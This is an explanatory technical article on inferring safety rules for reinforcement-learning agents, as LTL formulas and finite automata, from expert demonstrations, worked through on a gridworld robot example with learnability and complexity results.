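# Learning Safety Rules from Demonstrations as Temporal-Logic Formulas and Automata

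## What does it mean to learn a safety automaton from behaviour?

A safety automaton is a small finite-state machine that tracks what an agent does and detects when it breaks a rule. Engineers use these machines for rules that depend on history, such as "after touching water, do not use the charger until dry", and train agents to follow them by penalising each violation the machine detects. Usually a person writes the rule first. Learning a safety automaton from behaviour means inferring the machine when nobody has written the rule down, using recorded runs of an expert who followed the rule and sometimes other information.

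### Runs, labels and budgets

Reinforcement learning trains agents by reward and usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward are assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

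The running example is a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. It can try to move up, down, left or right, and with probability 1/32 the wind pushes it down whatever it tries. Some cells are water, some are drying mats, some are chargers and some are lava; the rest are plain floor. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step on a charger, so it does best to get there early. It must never touch lava, and after touching water it may not use a charger until it has crossed a drying mat. The example comes from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017). Several later papers reuse it, including *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), which adds the wind, and *L*LM* (2024).

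A label is a true-or-false fact about the current state. The robot's four labels are w (on water), d (on a drying mat), c (on a charger) and l (on lava). A labelling function L maps each cell to the set of labels that are true there. As the robot moves through a sequence of cells, it produces a sequence of label sets, called the trace of the run. Every rule below is a condition on traces, so the same rule can apply to different grids as long as the labels keep their meaning.

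A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, a cost, and a budget. Write k(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s (the usual letter, c, already stands for the charger) and b for the budget. The agent's problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t k(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b .$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the most popular ways to state a safety constraint, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. A hard constraint sets the budget at the lowest cost any run can have, which is usually zero. A soft constraint tolerates some costly runs as long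 as the average cost stays within the budget.

Because of the wind, a step that starts directly above lava has a 1/32 chance, about 3%, of ending in it. If touching lava counts as 1 against the budget, a budget of 0.05 allows a route with one such step but not a route with two, which has a risk of about 6%. A budget of zero rules out every route that passes directly above lava, however long the detour.

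### The rule as a formula and as an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences. It joins labels with the ordinary connectives not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and implies (→), and it adds operators for time. G φ means that φ holds always, F φ that it holds eventually, X φ that it holds at the next step. φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, and that ψ does come. The weak version, φ W ψ, allows ψ never to come, in which case φ must hold for good. The robot's rule is

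$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg l \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big(w \rightarrow (\neg c \;\mathbf{W}\; d)\big).$$

In words: never lava, and whenever the robot is on water, no charger from then on unless a mat comes first.

The formula uses W because U would require a wet robot to reach a mat eventually, and no finite record could prove that the robot had failed to, since it might still dry itself on the next step. W allows a robot to get wet and then stand still forever, so every violation happens at a definite step, when the robot is on lava or is on a charger while wet.

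The condition is a safety rule because a finite trace is enough to break it, and nothing that happens later can repair the breach. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a finite trace as respecting such a rule as long as it contains no breach so far. "Eventually charge" is a liveness requirement, which no finite trace can break. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, rely on the fact that every temporal-logic constraint splits into a safety part and a liveness part. In the running example, the reward already draws the robot to the charger, so the rule needs only the safety part. The automaton below therefore accepts a run that never recharges, but the source of the example, an automaton that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Shah's team drew in 2021, rejects it.

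A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, a start state, a transition function δ that maps a state and an input symbol to the next state, and a set of accepting states. It reads a trace one label set at a time and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. The version of LTL for finite traces, LTLf, converts to this form without loss: for any LTLf formula, as *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) sets out, one can construct a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. Four labels give sixteen possible label sets. If no cell carries two labels, only five of them occur, and the robot's rule becomes a machine with three states:

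| Current state | plain floor | w | d | c | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start, accepting) | Dry | Wet | Dry | Dry | Violated |
| Wet (accepting) | Wet | Wet | Dry | Violated | Violated |
| Violated (rejecting) | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

On the run floor, water, floor, mat, floor, charger, the automaton passes through the states Dry, Wet, Wet, Dry, Dry, Dry and accepts. On the run floor, water, floor, floor, charger, mat, charger, it passes through Dry, Wet, Wet, Wet, Violated, Violated, Violated. The late visit to the mat does not change the state, because no transition leads out of Violated.

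Vazquez-Chanlatte and Jha's team counted two bits of memory for the water part of the rule, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has ever recharged while wet. Two bits give four states, but three are enough, because once the robot has broken the rule by recharging while wet, it no longer matters whether it is wet. The three-state and four-state machines accept exactly the same traces. The rule is that set of traces, so a learner that outputs either machine has learned the rule.

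### Why a cost on the current cell is not enough

Putting a cost on certain cells is simpler than using an automaton and works for lava, but it cannot capture the water rule. Consider a block of four cells with floor at the top left, water at the top right, a mat at the bottom left and a charger at the bottom right. The route floor, water, floor, mat, charger obeys the rule. The route floor, mat, floor, water, charger breaks it, because the robot gets wet after visiting the mat. Both routes visit each cell the same number of times, so their total costs are equal whatever costs a designer assigns, and any budget that allows the first route also allows the second.

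Putting costs on moves does not help in general either. In this block, a designer could put a cost on the move from the water straight onto the charger, but that move would not exist if a strip of floor separated the two. Every move on the unlawful route would then also belong to some lawful route. A robot going from the water to the mat makes the first move, off the water and onto the floor, and a dry robot makes the last, from the floor onto the charger. If the budget is zero and costs are never negative, every move on a lawful route must cost nothing, so the unlawful route costs nothing too.

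The limitation matters because many methods only look for costs of this kind. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) restricts its method to Markovian constraints, which depend only on the current state and action. The method cannot learn the water rule unless someone adds wetness to the state by hand.

### The product process

The remedy is to put the missing memory into the state. The product process is a new decision problem whose states are pairs (s, q) of a cell and an automaton state. When the robot acts, the cell changes with the old probabilities, and the automaton state follows from the label of the new cell:

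$$P^\times\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The grid has 64 cells and the automaton has three states, so the product process has 192 states. The floor cell next to the charger is now three states, so a policy can step onto the charger when dry and turn back to the mat when wet. Storing the whole history would also restore the Markov property, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses the result that every policy for the product has an equivalent history-dependent policy for the original problem, and vice versa.

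Now charge a cost of 1 at the step on which the automaton enters Violated, and 0 at every other step. A run can enter Violated at most once, because it cannot leave, so its total cost K is 1 if the run breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. The expectation of a quantity that takes only the values 0 and 1 is the probability of the 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = 1 \cdot \Pr(\text{run breaks the rule}) + 0 \cdot \Pr(\text{run keeps it}) = \Pr(\text{run breaks the rule}).$$

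The budget b therefore caps the probability that the robot breaks the rule. With b = 0.01, it may do so in at most one run in a hundred.

The equality depends on assigning the cost only on entry to Violated. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead assigns a cost of 1 to each state that violates the requirement, which gives the agent a finer learning signal. The total is still zero exactly when no state in the run violates the requirement, but it now counts the violating states. If the robot incurred a cost of 1 at every step spent in Violated, a breach at step 10 of a 50-step run would produce a total of 41, and a policy that did this in 1% of runs would have an expected cost of 0.41 rather than 0.01.

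Bounding the expected number of unsafe steps also bounds the probability of having any. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one over T+1 steps, so a run with U unsafe steps has a total penalty of U − δ. If the expected total is at most zero, then E[U] ≤ δ, and the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ because it cannot exceed E[U]. The converse fails, since a policy that rarely violates can still exceed the bound on E[U] if its violations last many steps. Counting only the first entry into an unsafe state fixes this because U is then at most 1.

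Discounting causes an error in the other direction. Most reinforcement learning software weights a cost t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a breach at step 50 then counts as only about 0.6, so a budget of 0.01 allows a policy that breaches at that step in 1.65% of runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds the excess over the budget for its own cost function and finds that this excess shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ.

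### The forward and the inverse problem

In the forward problem, the MDP, the labels, the automaton and the budget are given, and the task is to find the policy that earns the most reward within the budget. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, fed the agent's transitions to a DFA, set the cost by the DFA's state, and gave that state to the agent as an extra input. They tested this on twelve tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments where robots move among hazards. The extra input lowered violations in nine tasks and raised them in three, compared with the same training method without it. The rule in these tasks was about distance to hazards and needed little memory, so this is a weak test of the idea.

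Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compile LTL rules into automata that emit costs. During training, they raise the weight on these costs when the agent exceeds its cost limit and lower it when the agent stays under. In a simulated arena with coloured zones, agents trained with two variants of their method hit the walls in 4.3% and 4.7% of cases, compared with 6.0% for the standard constrained method and 3.7% for training without any constraint. These differences all fall within the spread between the three random seeds. Manganaris and colleagues object to summing costs when the constraint is hard. They argue that predicting a long sum is needlessly difficult if the only question is whether the run ever becomes unsafe, so they train a classifier to answer that question instead. The forward problem is therefore well defined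 but still takes effort to solve, which matters here because many methods for the inverse problem must solve it repeatedly.

In the inverse problem, the learner has demonstrations, which are recorded runs of an expert acting under an unknown true rule, and must output a learned rule. Anwar and colleagues give the general form for CMDPs, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Given the expert's runs, the MDP without its cost function, and the budget, the learner must recover a cost function under which the optimal policy would generate the same runs. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) extend this to temporal logic in *ILCL*. They look for a formula that every expert run satisfies and for which the best policy obeying it earns about as much as the expert did. To train that policy, they build the product process from each candidate formula's DFA. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning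 to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also start from visible rewards and hidden costs, but they want to output a safe policy. A policy is good for the grid it was trained on, whereas a person can read an automaton over labels and apply it to another grid.

Since a rule is a set of traces, a learned rule can go wrong in two ways. A permissive error is a trace that the learned rule allows but the true rule forbids, and a restrictive error is the reverse. If the learner outputs only "never lava", the trace water, floor, charger is a permissive error. If it outputs "never lava and never water", the trace water, mat, charger is a restrictive error. One rule can make both errors. Suppose the learner decides that a wet robot must cross plain floor before it charges, perhaps because every run in the data did. The learned rule then wrongly allows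 water, floor, charger and wrongly forbids water, mat, charger. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) score recovered obstacles for a robot arm by false positives and false negatives, the spatial counterparts of these errors.

### What the learner has to work with

Methods for the inverse problem differ mostly in what they take for granted.

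The choice of labels limits which rules an automaton can express. If the robot's sensors do not distinguish a drying mat from plain floor, no automaton over the remaining labels can express the water rule. Most methods for learning formulas and automata assume that someone has already chosen the right labels.

A learner that knows the reward knows what the expert was trying to get. Without the reward, a detour is hard to interpret, because the expert may have been avoiding something or may have preferred that route. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that researchers therefore usually assume the reward is known and infer only the constraint.

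The dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities, let a learner distinguish the demonstrator's choices from accidents. If wind pushes a robot onto water, this gives no evidence about whether water is allowed. Some methods need the probabilities written out, while others need only a simulator they can sample from.

Runs that violate a safety rule are the most direct evidence of what it forbids, but they are also the hardest to get. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that collecting them may be infeasible or dangerous in domains such as autonomous vehicles and medical devices. With only compliant runs, the smallest formula that fits the data is "true", which allows every run.

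Finally, a teacher can answer questions or supply what the demonstrations lack. In the experiments of *L*LM*, the learner gets a few demonstrations and a description in ordinary language that leaves out the drying rule, and neither alone was enough to guess the right automaton consistently. Qiu and colleagues let the learner choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. The teacher may also provide part of the answer in advance. Watanabe and colleagues assume that a person has written the safety rule, and they learn the rest of the task subject to that rule.

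| | Reward | Dynamics | Labels | Violating runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LTL learning, as Neider and Roy define it | not used | not used | given | given |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2017) | none; the rule is the whole task | given | given | possible among the demonstrations, but unmarked |
| Anwar and colleagues | given | simulator | none; works on raw states and actions | none; compares the expert with its own policy |
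| Cho and colleagues | given | simulator | learns thresholds on state variables | none; compares the expert with its own policies |

### Where the problem came from

The oldest work on learning such rules comes from software verification. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves that a system meets a stated requirement, needs someone to state the requirement precisely, a step that Neider and Roy describe as tedious, error-prone and a major bottleneck. Researchers responded with specification mining, which searches for a formula or automaton that fits examples of a system's behaviour. In the standard LTL version, the input is a set of good traces and a set of bad ones, and the goal is the smallest formula that every good trace satisfies and no bad one does. Without the size condition, one could always write a long formula that merely lists the differences between the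 examples.

Roboticists came to the problem from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that explains an expert's behaviour. In 2017, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Jha's team showed that a learned reward can lead to unsafe behaviour when the environment changes. On a version of the grid without water and mats, they applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, to demonstrations of a robot that recharges and avoids lava. An agent that maximised the learned reward behaved well on that grid. But when they removed one charging cell, the best route under the same reward and discount factor ran through the lava. They argued for learning rules instead of rewards because a rule such as "never lava" would still have applied after the change. Work on constraints took a middle course, treating the reward as known and searching for the missing constraints.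 Scobee and Sastry formulated this search in 2020 for small discrete worlds, and Anwar and colleagues extended it to continuous ones with neural networks.

The third source is the restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues named after the *Star Wars* device that restricts a droid's behaviour. Their bolt is an LTLf formula, expressed as a DFA and attached to a learning agent from outside. It gives the agent extra reward when a run satisfies the formula, and passes it the automaton's current state as an extra input. The agent does not need to perceive the facts in the formula. In their example, a robot serves drinks at a party under the rule that minors get no alcohol, and only the bolt has access to the guests' ages. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) replaces the reward for compliance with a penalty for violation,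 which brings the construction close to the automaton cost above. In both versions a person writes the formula, and learning it from traces is another form of the inverse problem.

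## Why can compliant traces alone not settle the rule?

If the learner has only traces of runs that obeyed the true rule, and no information about the reward, the grid or the wind, its task is a problem in formal language theory, which studies sets of sequences. Each label set is a letter, a trace is a word, and a rule is a language, the set of words it allows. Compliant traces are positive examples, and a trace marked as a violation would be a negative example.

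A trace that keeps a safety rule contains no breach, so each of its prefixes (the shorter traces it begins with) keeps the rule too. Other languages may lack this property. One demonstration of a safety rule therefore supplies many positive examples. For instance, the run water, mat, charger also shows that the robot may step on water and stop there.

### Two rules that always fit

Any set of compliant traces is consistent with both a rule that lets the robot do anything and a rule that allows only the recorded traces and their prefixes. Every other safety rule that fits the data is stricter than the first and looser than the second, because it must allow at least the recorded traces.

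More demonstrations narrow this range from one side only, because a compliant trace can show that a learned rule is too restrictive but never that it is too permissive. *Learning Regular Languages from Simple Positive Examples* (Denis, 2001) makes the general point that no positive example can refute a hypothesis that is too general. If a learner has settled on "never lava", watching more compliant robots dry themselves before charging will not correct it, because all of their traces satisfy "never lava".

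### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could at least arrive at the right language eventually. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes his model, identification in the limit. The learner receives an endless sequence of positive examples that includes every word of the language, in any order and with any repetitions. After each example it outputs a guess. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, although it need not know that it has reached that point. A class of languages is learnable if one learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the examples.

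Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in the limit from positive examples alone when the class of possible languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. The regular languages, which are the languages that DFAs accept, form such a class.

Safety rules do not meet that condition as it stands. The language whose only word is "water, mat" is finite, but it is not a safety rule because it leaves out the prefix "water". They do, however, meet a more general condition that Johnson (2004) uses to prove the theorem in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. It requires an endless chain of ever larger languages, plus one more language that contains exactly the words found somewhere in the chain. Take the rules

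$$R_n = \text{“the robot spends at most } n \text{ steps on a charger”}, \qquad R_0 \subset R_1 \subset R_2 \subset \dots$$

For each n, "take at most n charger steps" is a safety rule, because a robot that exceeds the limit cannot undo the violation. An automaton with n + 2 states enforces the rule by counting. Any finite trace has finitely many charger steps, so it obeys at least one of these rules. Their union is therefore the trivial safety rule, which lets the robot do anything.

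For any learner, we can construct a sequence of traces on which it fails. We first show it traces without charging until it settles on R₀, then mix in traces with one charger step until it settles on R₁, and so on, eventually including every possible trace. If the learner never settles on Rₙ at some stage n, we keep showing it traces from Rₙ forever, so it fails to identify Rₙ from a complete sequence. If it settles at every stage, it changes its guess infinitely often on a complete sequence for "the robot may do anything", and so fails to identify that rule.

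A cautious learner guesses that the limit is the highest number of charger steps it has seen in any trace. It identifies every Rₙ, but if there is no limit, it raises its guess forever. A bold learner concludes that there is no limit as soon as it sees a trace with ten charger steps. If the limit is in fact ten, no compliant trace will correct it. Johnson stresses that the theorem covers every learner, whatever its biases or memory, so building in a preference for general or simple rules does not avoid the problem.

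The difficulty comes more from the lack of violations than from the form of the rules. In *Inference of Omega-Languages from Prefixes*, de la Higuera and Janodet (2001) study how to learn languages of infinite runs from finite prefixes, each labelled by whether some allowed run continues it. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that identifies the safety languages from these prefixes, and they prove that no class strictly containing the safety languages is learnable from such data. So even safety rules, which are about as favourable a target as any when the learner sees violations, cannot be identified from compliant traces alone.

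A robot may not need to identify the rule. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) contrasts identification with generation, in which the learner only has to produce new words of the language without identifying it. Generation is possible from positive examples even if an adversary chooses them. It might be enough for a robot that only has to find a new compliant run, but not for a person who wants to read the rule or a robot that has to judge a particular shortcut.

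### Merging states

Practical methods often start with the strictest rule that fits the demonstrations, then loosen it. For example, suppose the two demonstrations are "c" and "w d c", with steps on plain floor left out. The prefix tree is the automaton with one state for each prefix: the start, after "c", after "w", after "w d" and after "w d c". All five states accept, and any label without an edge leads to Violated. This tree forbids many harmless behaviors, such as charging for two steps in a row, crossing a mat while dry, or getting wet a second time.

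To generalise, the learner merges states, assuming that the histories leading to them make no difference to what the robot may do next. The merged state keeps the outgoing edges of both originals. If two of these edges have the same label, their target states must also merge to keep the machine deterministic.

Suppose we merge the start with the state after "w d". Both have an edge for c, so the two states after charging also merge. A robot that has crossed the mat is then in the same state as one that never got wet, and a wet robot's only edge is to the mat. The automaton therefore tracks whether the robot is wet, as the water rule requires. If we instead merge the start with the state after "w", the resulting state has edges for c, for d, and for w back to itself. The automaton then accepts "w c", so the robot may charge while wet.

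| Rule | "w c" | "c c" | "d c" | "w d w d c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | forbids | allows | allows | allows |
| Prefix tree | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Start merged with the state after "w d" | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows |
| Start merged with the state after "w" | allows | forbids | allows | forbids |

Both merged machines accept both demonstrations. Each also allows one of the three harmless new traces in the table, so testing on more compliant traces might not favour the safe machine. Even the safe machine is incomplete. Merging the state reached after charging into the start state would let the robot keep charging, but only another demonstration could show that a dry robot may cross a mat.

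A merge is wrong when it joins two states and the true rule allows some continuation from one but forbids it from the other. In the teaching scheme that Denis describes, the teacher supplies strings that separate every pair of states that must stay apart, and the learner merges any states it cannot distinguish. RPNI, a 1992 algorithm by Oncina and Garcia, uses negative examples to separate states. It builds DFAs from positive and negative words, as Bohn and Löding (2021) recount in *Constructing deterministic ω-automata from examples by an extension of the RPNI algorithm*. Here, the single trace "w c", marked as a violation, would block the bad merge, and a safety rule written in advance could block it too. Compliant traces alone never separate two states of a safety automaton, so a learner that merges all states it cannot distinguish ends with one accepting state that loops on w, d and c,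 which is the rule "never lava".

Some classes of languages have a merging criterion that works on positive examples, such as the k-reversible languages, which Dana Angluin identified in 1982. A safety rule is k-reversible if any two allowed traces with the same last k steps allow the same continuations. The robot's rule does not meet this condition for any k once plain floor is back in the traces. A robot that walks over water and then takes k steps on floor has the same last k steps as one that has only walked on floor, but the wet robot may not charge until it reaches a mat.

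### Small machines with small languages

In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) try to avoid both trivial rules. Building on a 2018 proposal by Avellaneda and Petrenko, they have the learner find a language-minimal DFA that accepts every positive example and has at most n states, where n is chosen in advance. Language-minimal means that no other DFA within the size bound accepts all the examples and has a strictly smaller language. The size bound keeps the DFA from just storing the data, and language minimality keeps it from accepting everything.

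A language-minimal DFA learned from demonstrations need not be a safety automaton. If every demonstration ends on a charger, the rule "the last step is on a charger" fits the data, and a robot halfway to the charger would count as breaking it. Adding all prefixes of the demonstrations to the positive examples solves this. If a DFA accepts all of these examples, its rejecting states can be made impossible to leave. The demonstrations are still accepted, since their runs never visit a rejecting state, and the language can only shrink. A language-minimal DFA for such data is therefore always a safety automaton.

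On the two demonstrations "c" and "w d c" with their prefixes, the bound works like a dial between the trivial rules, if the count includes Violated:

- With n = 1, the robot may do anything.
- With n = 2, the result is "never lava".
- With n = 3, which is the size of the true automaton, more than one language-minimal rule exists. One lets a dry robot charge repeatedly and a wet robot only move to a mat. Another lets the robot step on water as often as it likes, then go to a mat or a charger, and after that only charge. The second rule allows "w c", and no three-state machine that fits the data can shrink either of them.
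- With n = 5 or more, the only language-minimal rule allows the recorded traces and their prefixes and nothing else.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that several language-minimal DFAs can exist. Their algorithm returns one of them, which on this data could be the rule under which the robot charges while wet.

The bound removes Gold's obstacle if it is large enough for the true automaton. Over a fixed set of labels, there are only finitely many DFAs with at most n states, and demonstrating a trace eliminates every rule that wrongly forbids it. Every remaining rule allows everything the true rule allows, so the true rule is the smallest and a language-minimal learner must output it. A finite number of compliant traces is therefore enough, but they must include traces that distinguish the true rule from every stricter competitor, such as one where the robot crosses a mat for no reason, or one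 where it gets wet, dries and gets wet again. Gold's model assumes that all of these traces will appear, but an expert heading for the charger may never produce them.

The algorithm for DFAs shrinks its guess step by step:

1. It starts with the one-state machine that accepts everything.
2. It writes a logical formula over true-or-false variables that some assignment satisfies exactly when there is a DFA within the bound that accepts all the examples and a strictly smaller language than the current guess.
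3. It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for such assignments. If the solver finds one, the algorithm reads the next guess off it and returns to step 2.
4. If the solver establishes that none exists, the current guess is language-minimal and the algorithm stops.

The difficult part is expressing "strictly smaller" in such a formula. The formula tracks every pair of states that the old and new machines can reach on the same word, and requires the new machine to reject wherever the old one does, so the new language is no larger. It also requires a word that the old machine accepts and the new one rejects, so the two languages differ. If such a word exists, there is one of length at most n².

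For LTLf formulas of size n, the corresponding bound on the length of distinguishing words is 2^(2ⁿ⁺¹), which has 617 digits for n = 10. The "semi-symbolic" algorithm for formulas therefore searches for distinguishing words only up to a fixed length (eight in the experiments), so it no longer guarantees language minimality.

They report three case studies. In the first, they drew 1,000 words from each of 28 random DFAs with 2 to 10 states and compared their algorithm with Avellaneda and Petrenko's, which shrinks its guess by generating its own negative examples. On average, the new algorithm needed 0.14 times as many iterations but 1.09 times as much running time. The comparison does not measure how close the learned machines came to the originals.

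The second study, which bears more directly on safety, used 12 common LTL patterns, among them "a₀ never happens" and "after a₁, a₀ never happens", and generated 10,000 compliant words of length 10 from each. The semi-symbolic algorithm ran 173.9% faster than one that relies only on generated negative examples. Its formula implied the true one, and so allowed nothing that the true one forbids, in five of the 12 cases, compared with three for the slower algorithm. In all the other cases, the learned formula allowed some words that the true one forbids, despite the 10,000 examples. The limit of 1,000 seconds per run and the cap on word length may be partly responsible, since both can stop the search while the language is still too large.

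The third study used 10,000 words in three clusters from a simulated drone, with features such as "low battery" and "change yaw angle". The learned formulas included "the drone either always glides or never glides" and "a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll". Both describe the flights, but we cannot tell from the flights whether a drone must roll when it turns or simply does so, so an engineer who enforced the second formula as a safety rule would be guessing.

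### The cost of finding small automata and formulas

Once the data also includes violations, the smallest automaton that fits is no longer trivial, but finding it is still hard. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) recount two classical results in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*. Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA consistent with given positive and negative examples is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP. Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that, assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a DFA whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest.

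Mascle and colleagues analysed temporal-logic formulas built from letters with F, G, X, "and" and "or", without negation or "until". Finding a smallest formula that separates good words from bad ones takes polynomial time for a few sets of these operators. It is NP-complete if the set contains X with "and", X with "or", F with "and", or G with "or", even with only two or three letters.

One of their proofs, for formulas using F and "or" with an unlimited number of letters, shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses the hitting set problem, which asks for a smallest collection of numbers that includes at least one from each of several given sets. Each set becomes a good word whose i-th letter is aᵢ if i belongs to the set and a filler letter otherwise. The only bad word consists entirely of filler. The formula "eventually one of these letters" separates the good words from the bad one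 exactly when the letters' indices hit every set. A method that always found the smallest formula quickly would therefore also solve the hitting set problem quickly.

Accepting a formula somewhat longer than necessary makes the search easier in some cases. With only X and "and", a polynomial-time algorithm finds a formula at most three times the smallest size, but unless P = NP, no such algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest. With F and "and" and an unlimited number of letters, the same assumption rules out even a constant factor. A short formula may also be the wrong one. Neider and Gavran (2018) point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* that several smallest formulas with different meanings can fit the same positive and negative examples, and their method may return any of them.

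Small rules are still practical to learn. A three-state safety automaton over five labels has two states the robot can leave. Each of those has five transitions, and each transition can go to any of the three states. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 machines, few enough to check one by one. If all sixteen label sets can occur, the count rises to 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. Mascle and colleagues describe a naive search through formulas that takes time proportional to 40ᵏ for formulas of size k over five letters, which is about 100 million at size 5 and 10¹⁶ at size 10.

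### When the missing traces count as evidence

In Gold's model, the order of the examples carries no information, and a trace that has not appeared yet may still come. People, however, also learn from which examples are missing. Denis asks why nobody who sees strings of 2, 8, 12 and 6 copies of the letter a concludes that any number of a's is allowed. If any number were allowed, an odd one should have appeared by now.

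Denis turns this into a learning model in which simple examples are more likely. Let r be a description of the true automaton, and let K(x | r) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a trace x given r, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given r. Each trace x is drawn with probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(x | r), so traces that are easy to derive from the rule come up often. The learner tests a hypothesis by computing some simple traces that should appear if the hypothesis is correct, then drawing more examples. If those traces do not appear, it rejects the hypothesis. Denis proves that in this model a learner can, with high probability, identify any regular language exactly from positive examples alone.

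In the robot example, "w c" is about as simple as a trace can be. If the true rule were only "never lava", that trace should appear early, so its continued absence would be evidence against that rule.

A teacher who picks illustrative runs might produce data of this kind, but a robot's expert is trying to reach the charger and chooses routes by their length and reward. The trace "w c" may be missing because the rule forbids it, or because no water lies near a charger on that grid and the route would have been a long detour. Its absence is informative only if the expert had something to gain from that route, which the traces do not record.

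## How does the expert's goal reveal what was forbidden?

When an expert passes up a route that would earn more reward, this is evidence that a rule forbids it. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, an agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal. There are two bridges, and the quicker route crosses the lower one. The expert knows that a lion sits on that bridge, so it takes the upper one. A learner that knows the reward but doesn't know about the lion can see that the expert took a longer route than necessary and infer that something rules out the lower bridge.

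In the running example, suppose the learner now knows the grid and the reward as well as the traces. If a wet robot walks past a charger, crosses a mat and comes back, it gives up several steps of charging. The trace "w c" is missing even though it would have earned more reward, which suggests that it is forbidden. This evidence is stronger the better the skipped route was and the more reliably the expert picks good routes.

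### The likelihood of a demonstration

Leave out the wind for now, so that each action has one outcome. The usual model of the demonstrator is the maximum-entropy expert, which Ziebart and colleagues brought into inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. Better runs are exponentially more likely, and the model assumes nothing else. For a run ξ with total reward R(ξ) and a rule φ,

$$P_\varphi(\xi) = \begin{cases} e^{\beta R(\xi)}/Z_\varphi & \text{if } \varphi \text{ allows } \xi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad Z_\varphi = \sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } \varphi} e^{\beta R(\xi)} .$$

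The sum covers all allowed runs up to a fixed length. The number β measures how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert picks runs at random, and at large β it almost always picks the best one. We set β = 1 for now.

Let Z be the same sum with no rule at all, and let p be the fraction of Z that comes from runs φ forbids. In other words, p is the probability that an expert who was free to break the rule would break it. Then Z_φ = (1 − p)Z. A run that φ allows keeps its numerator while the denominator shrinks, so its probability rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p). For a set D of N independent demonstrations, none of which breaks the rule,

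$$\frac{P_\varphi(D)}{P(D)} = \left(\frac{Z}{Z_\varphi}\right)^{N} = (1-p)^{-N}.$$

With p = 0.2 and N = 10, the factor is 0.8⁻¹⁰, or about 9.3, so an unconstrained robot would keep the rule in all ten runs by chance about one time in nine. Together, the ten demonstrations provide 3.2 bits of evidence, or 0.32 bits each.

Whether 3.2 bits is enough depends on how complicated the rule is. If a rule's prior probability halves with every extra bit of description length, Bayes' rule favours adding φ only when

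$$N \log_2 \frac{1}{1-p} > \text{added description length}.$$

Here φ is kept only if it adds less than 3.2 bits. In a simple code, "never lava" needs a two-state safety automaton. The one state it can leave has five transitions, each to either of two states, which makes 32 possible machines, or 5 bits. The full rule needs one of the 59,049 three-state machines, or 15.8 bits. Both figures leave out the bits that specify the machine's size. The water clause therefore adds 10.8 bits, and if it removes a fifth of the probability that remains under "never lava", it takes 34 demonstrations to justify including it.

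### The same rule on two grids

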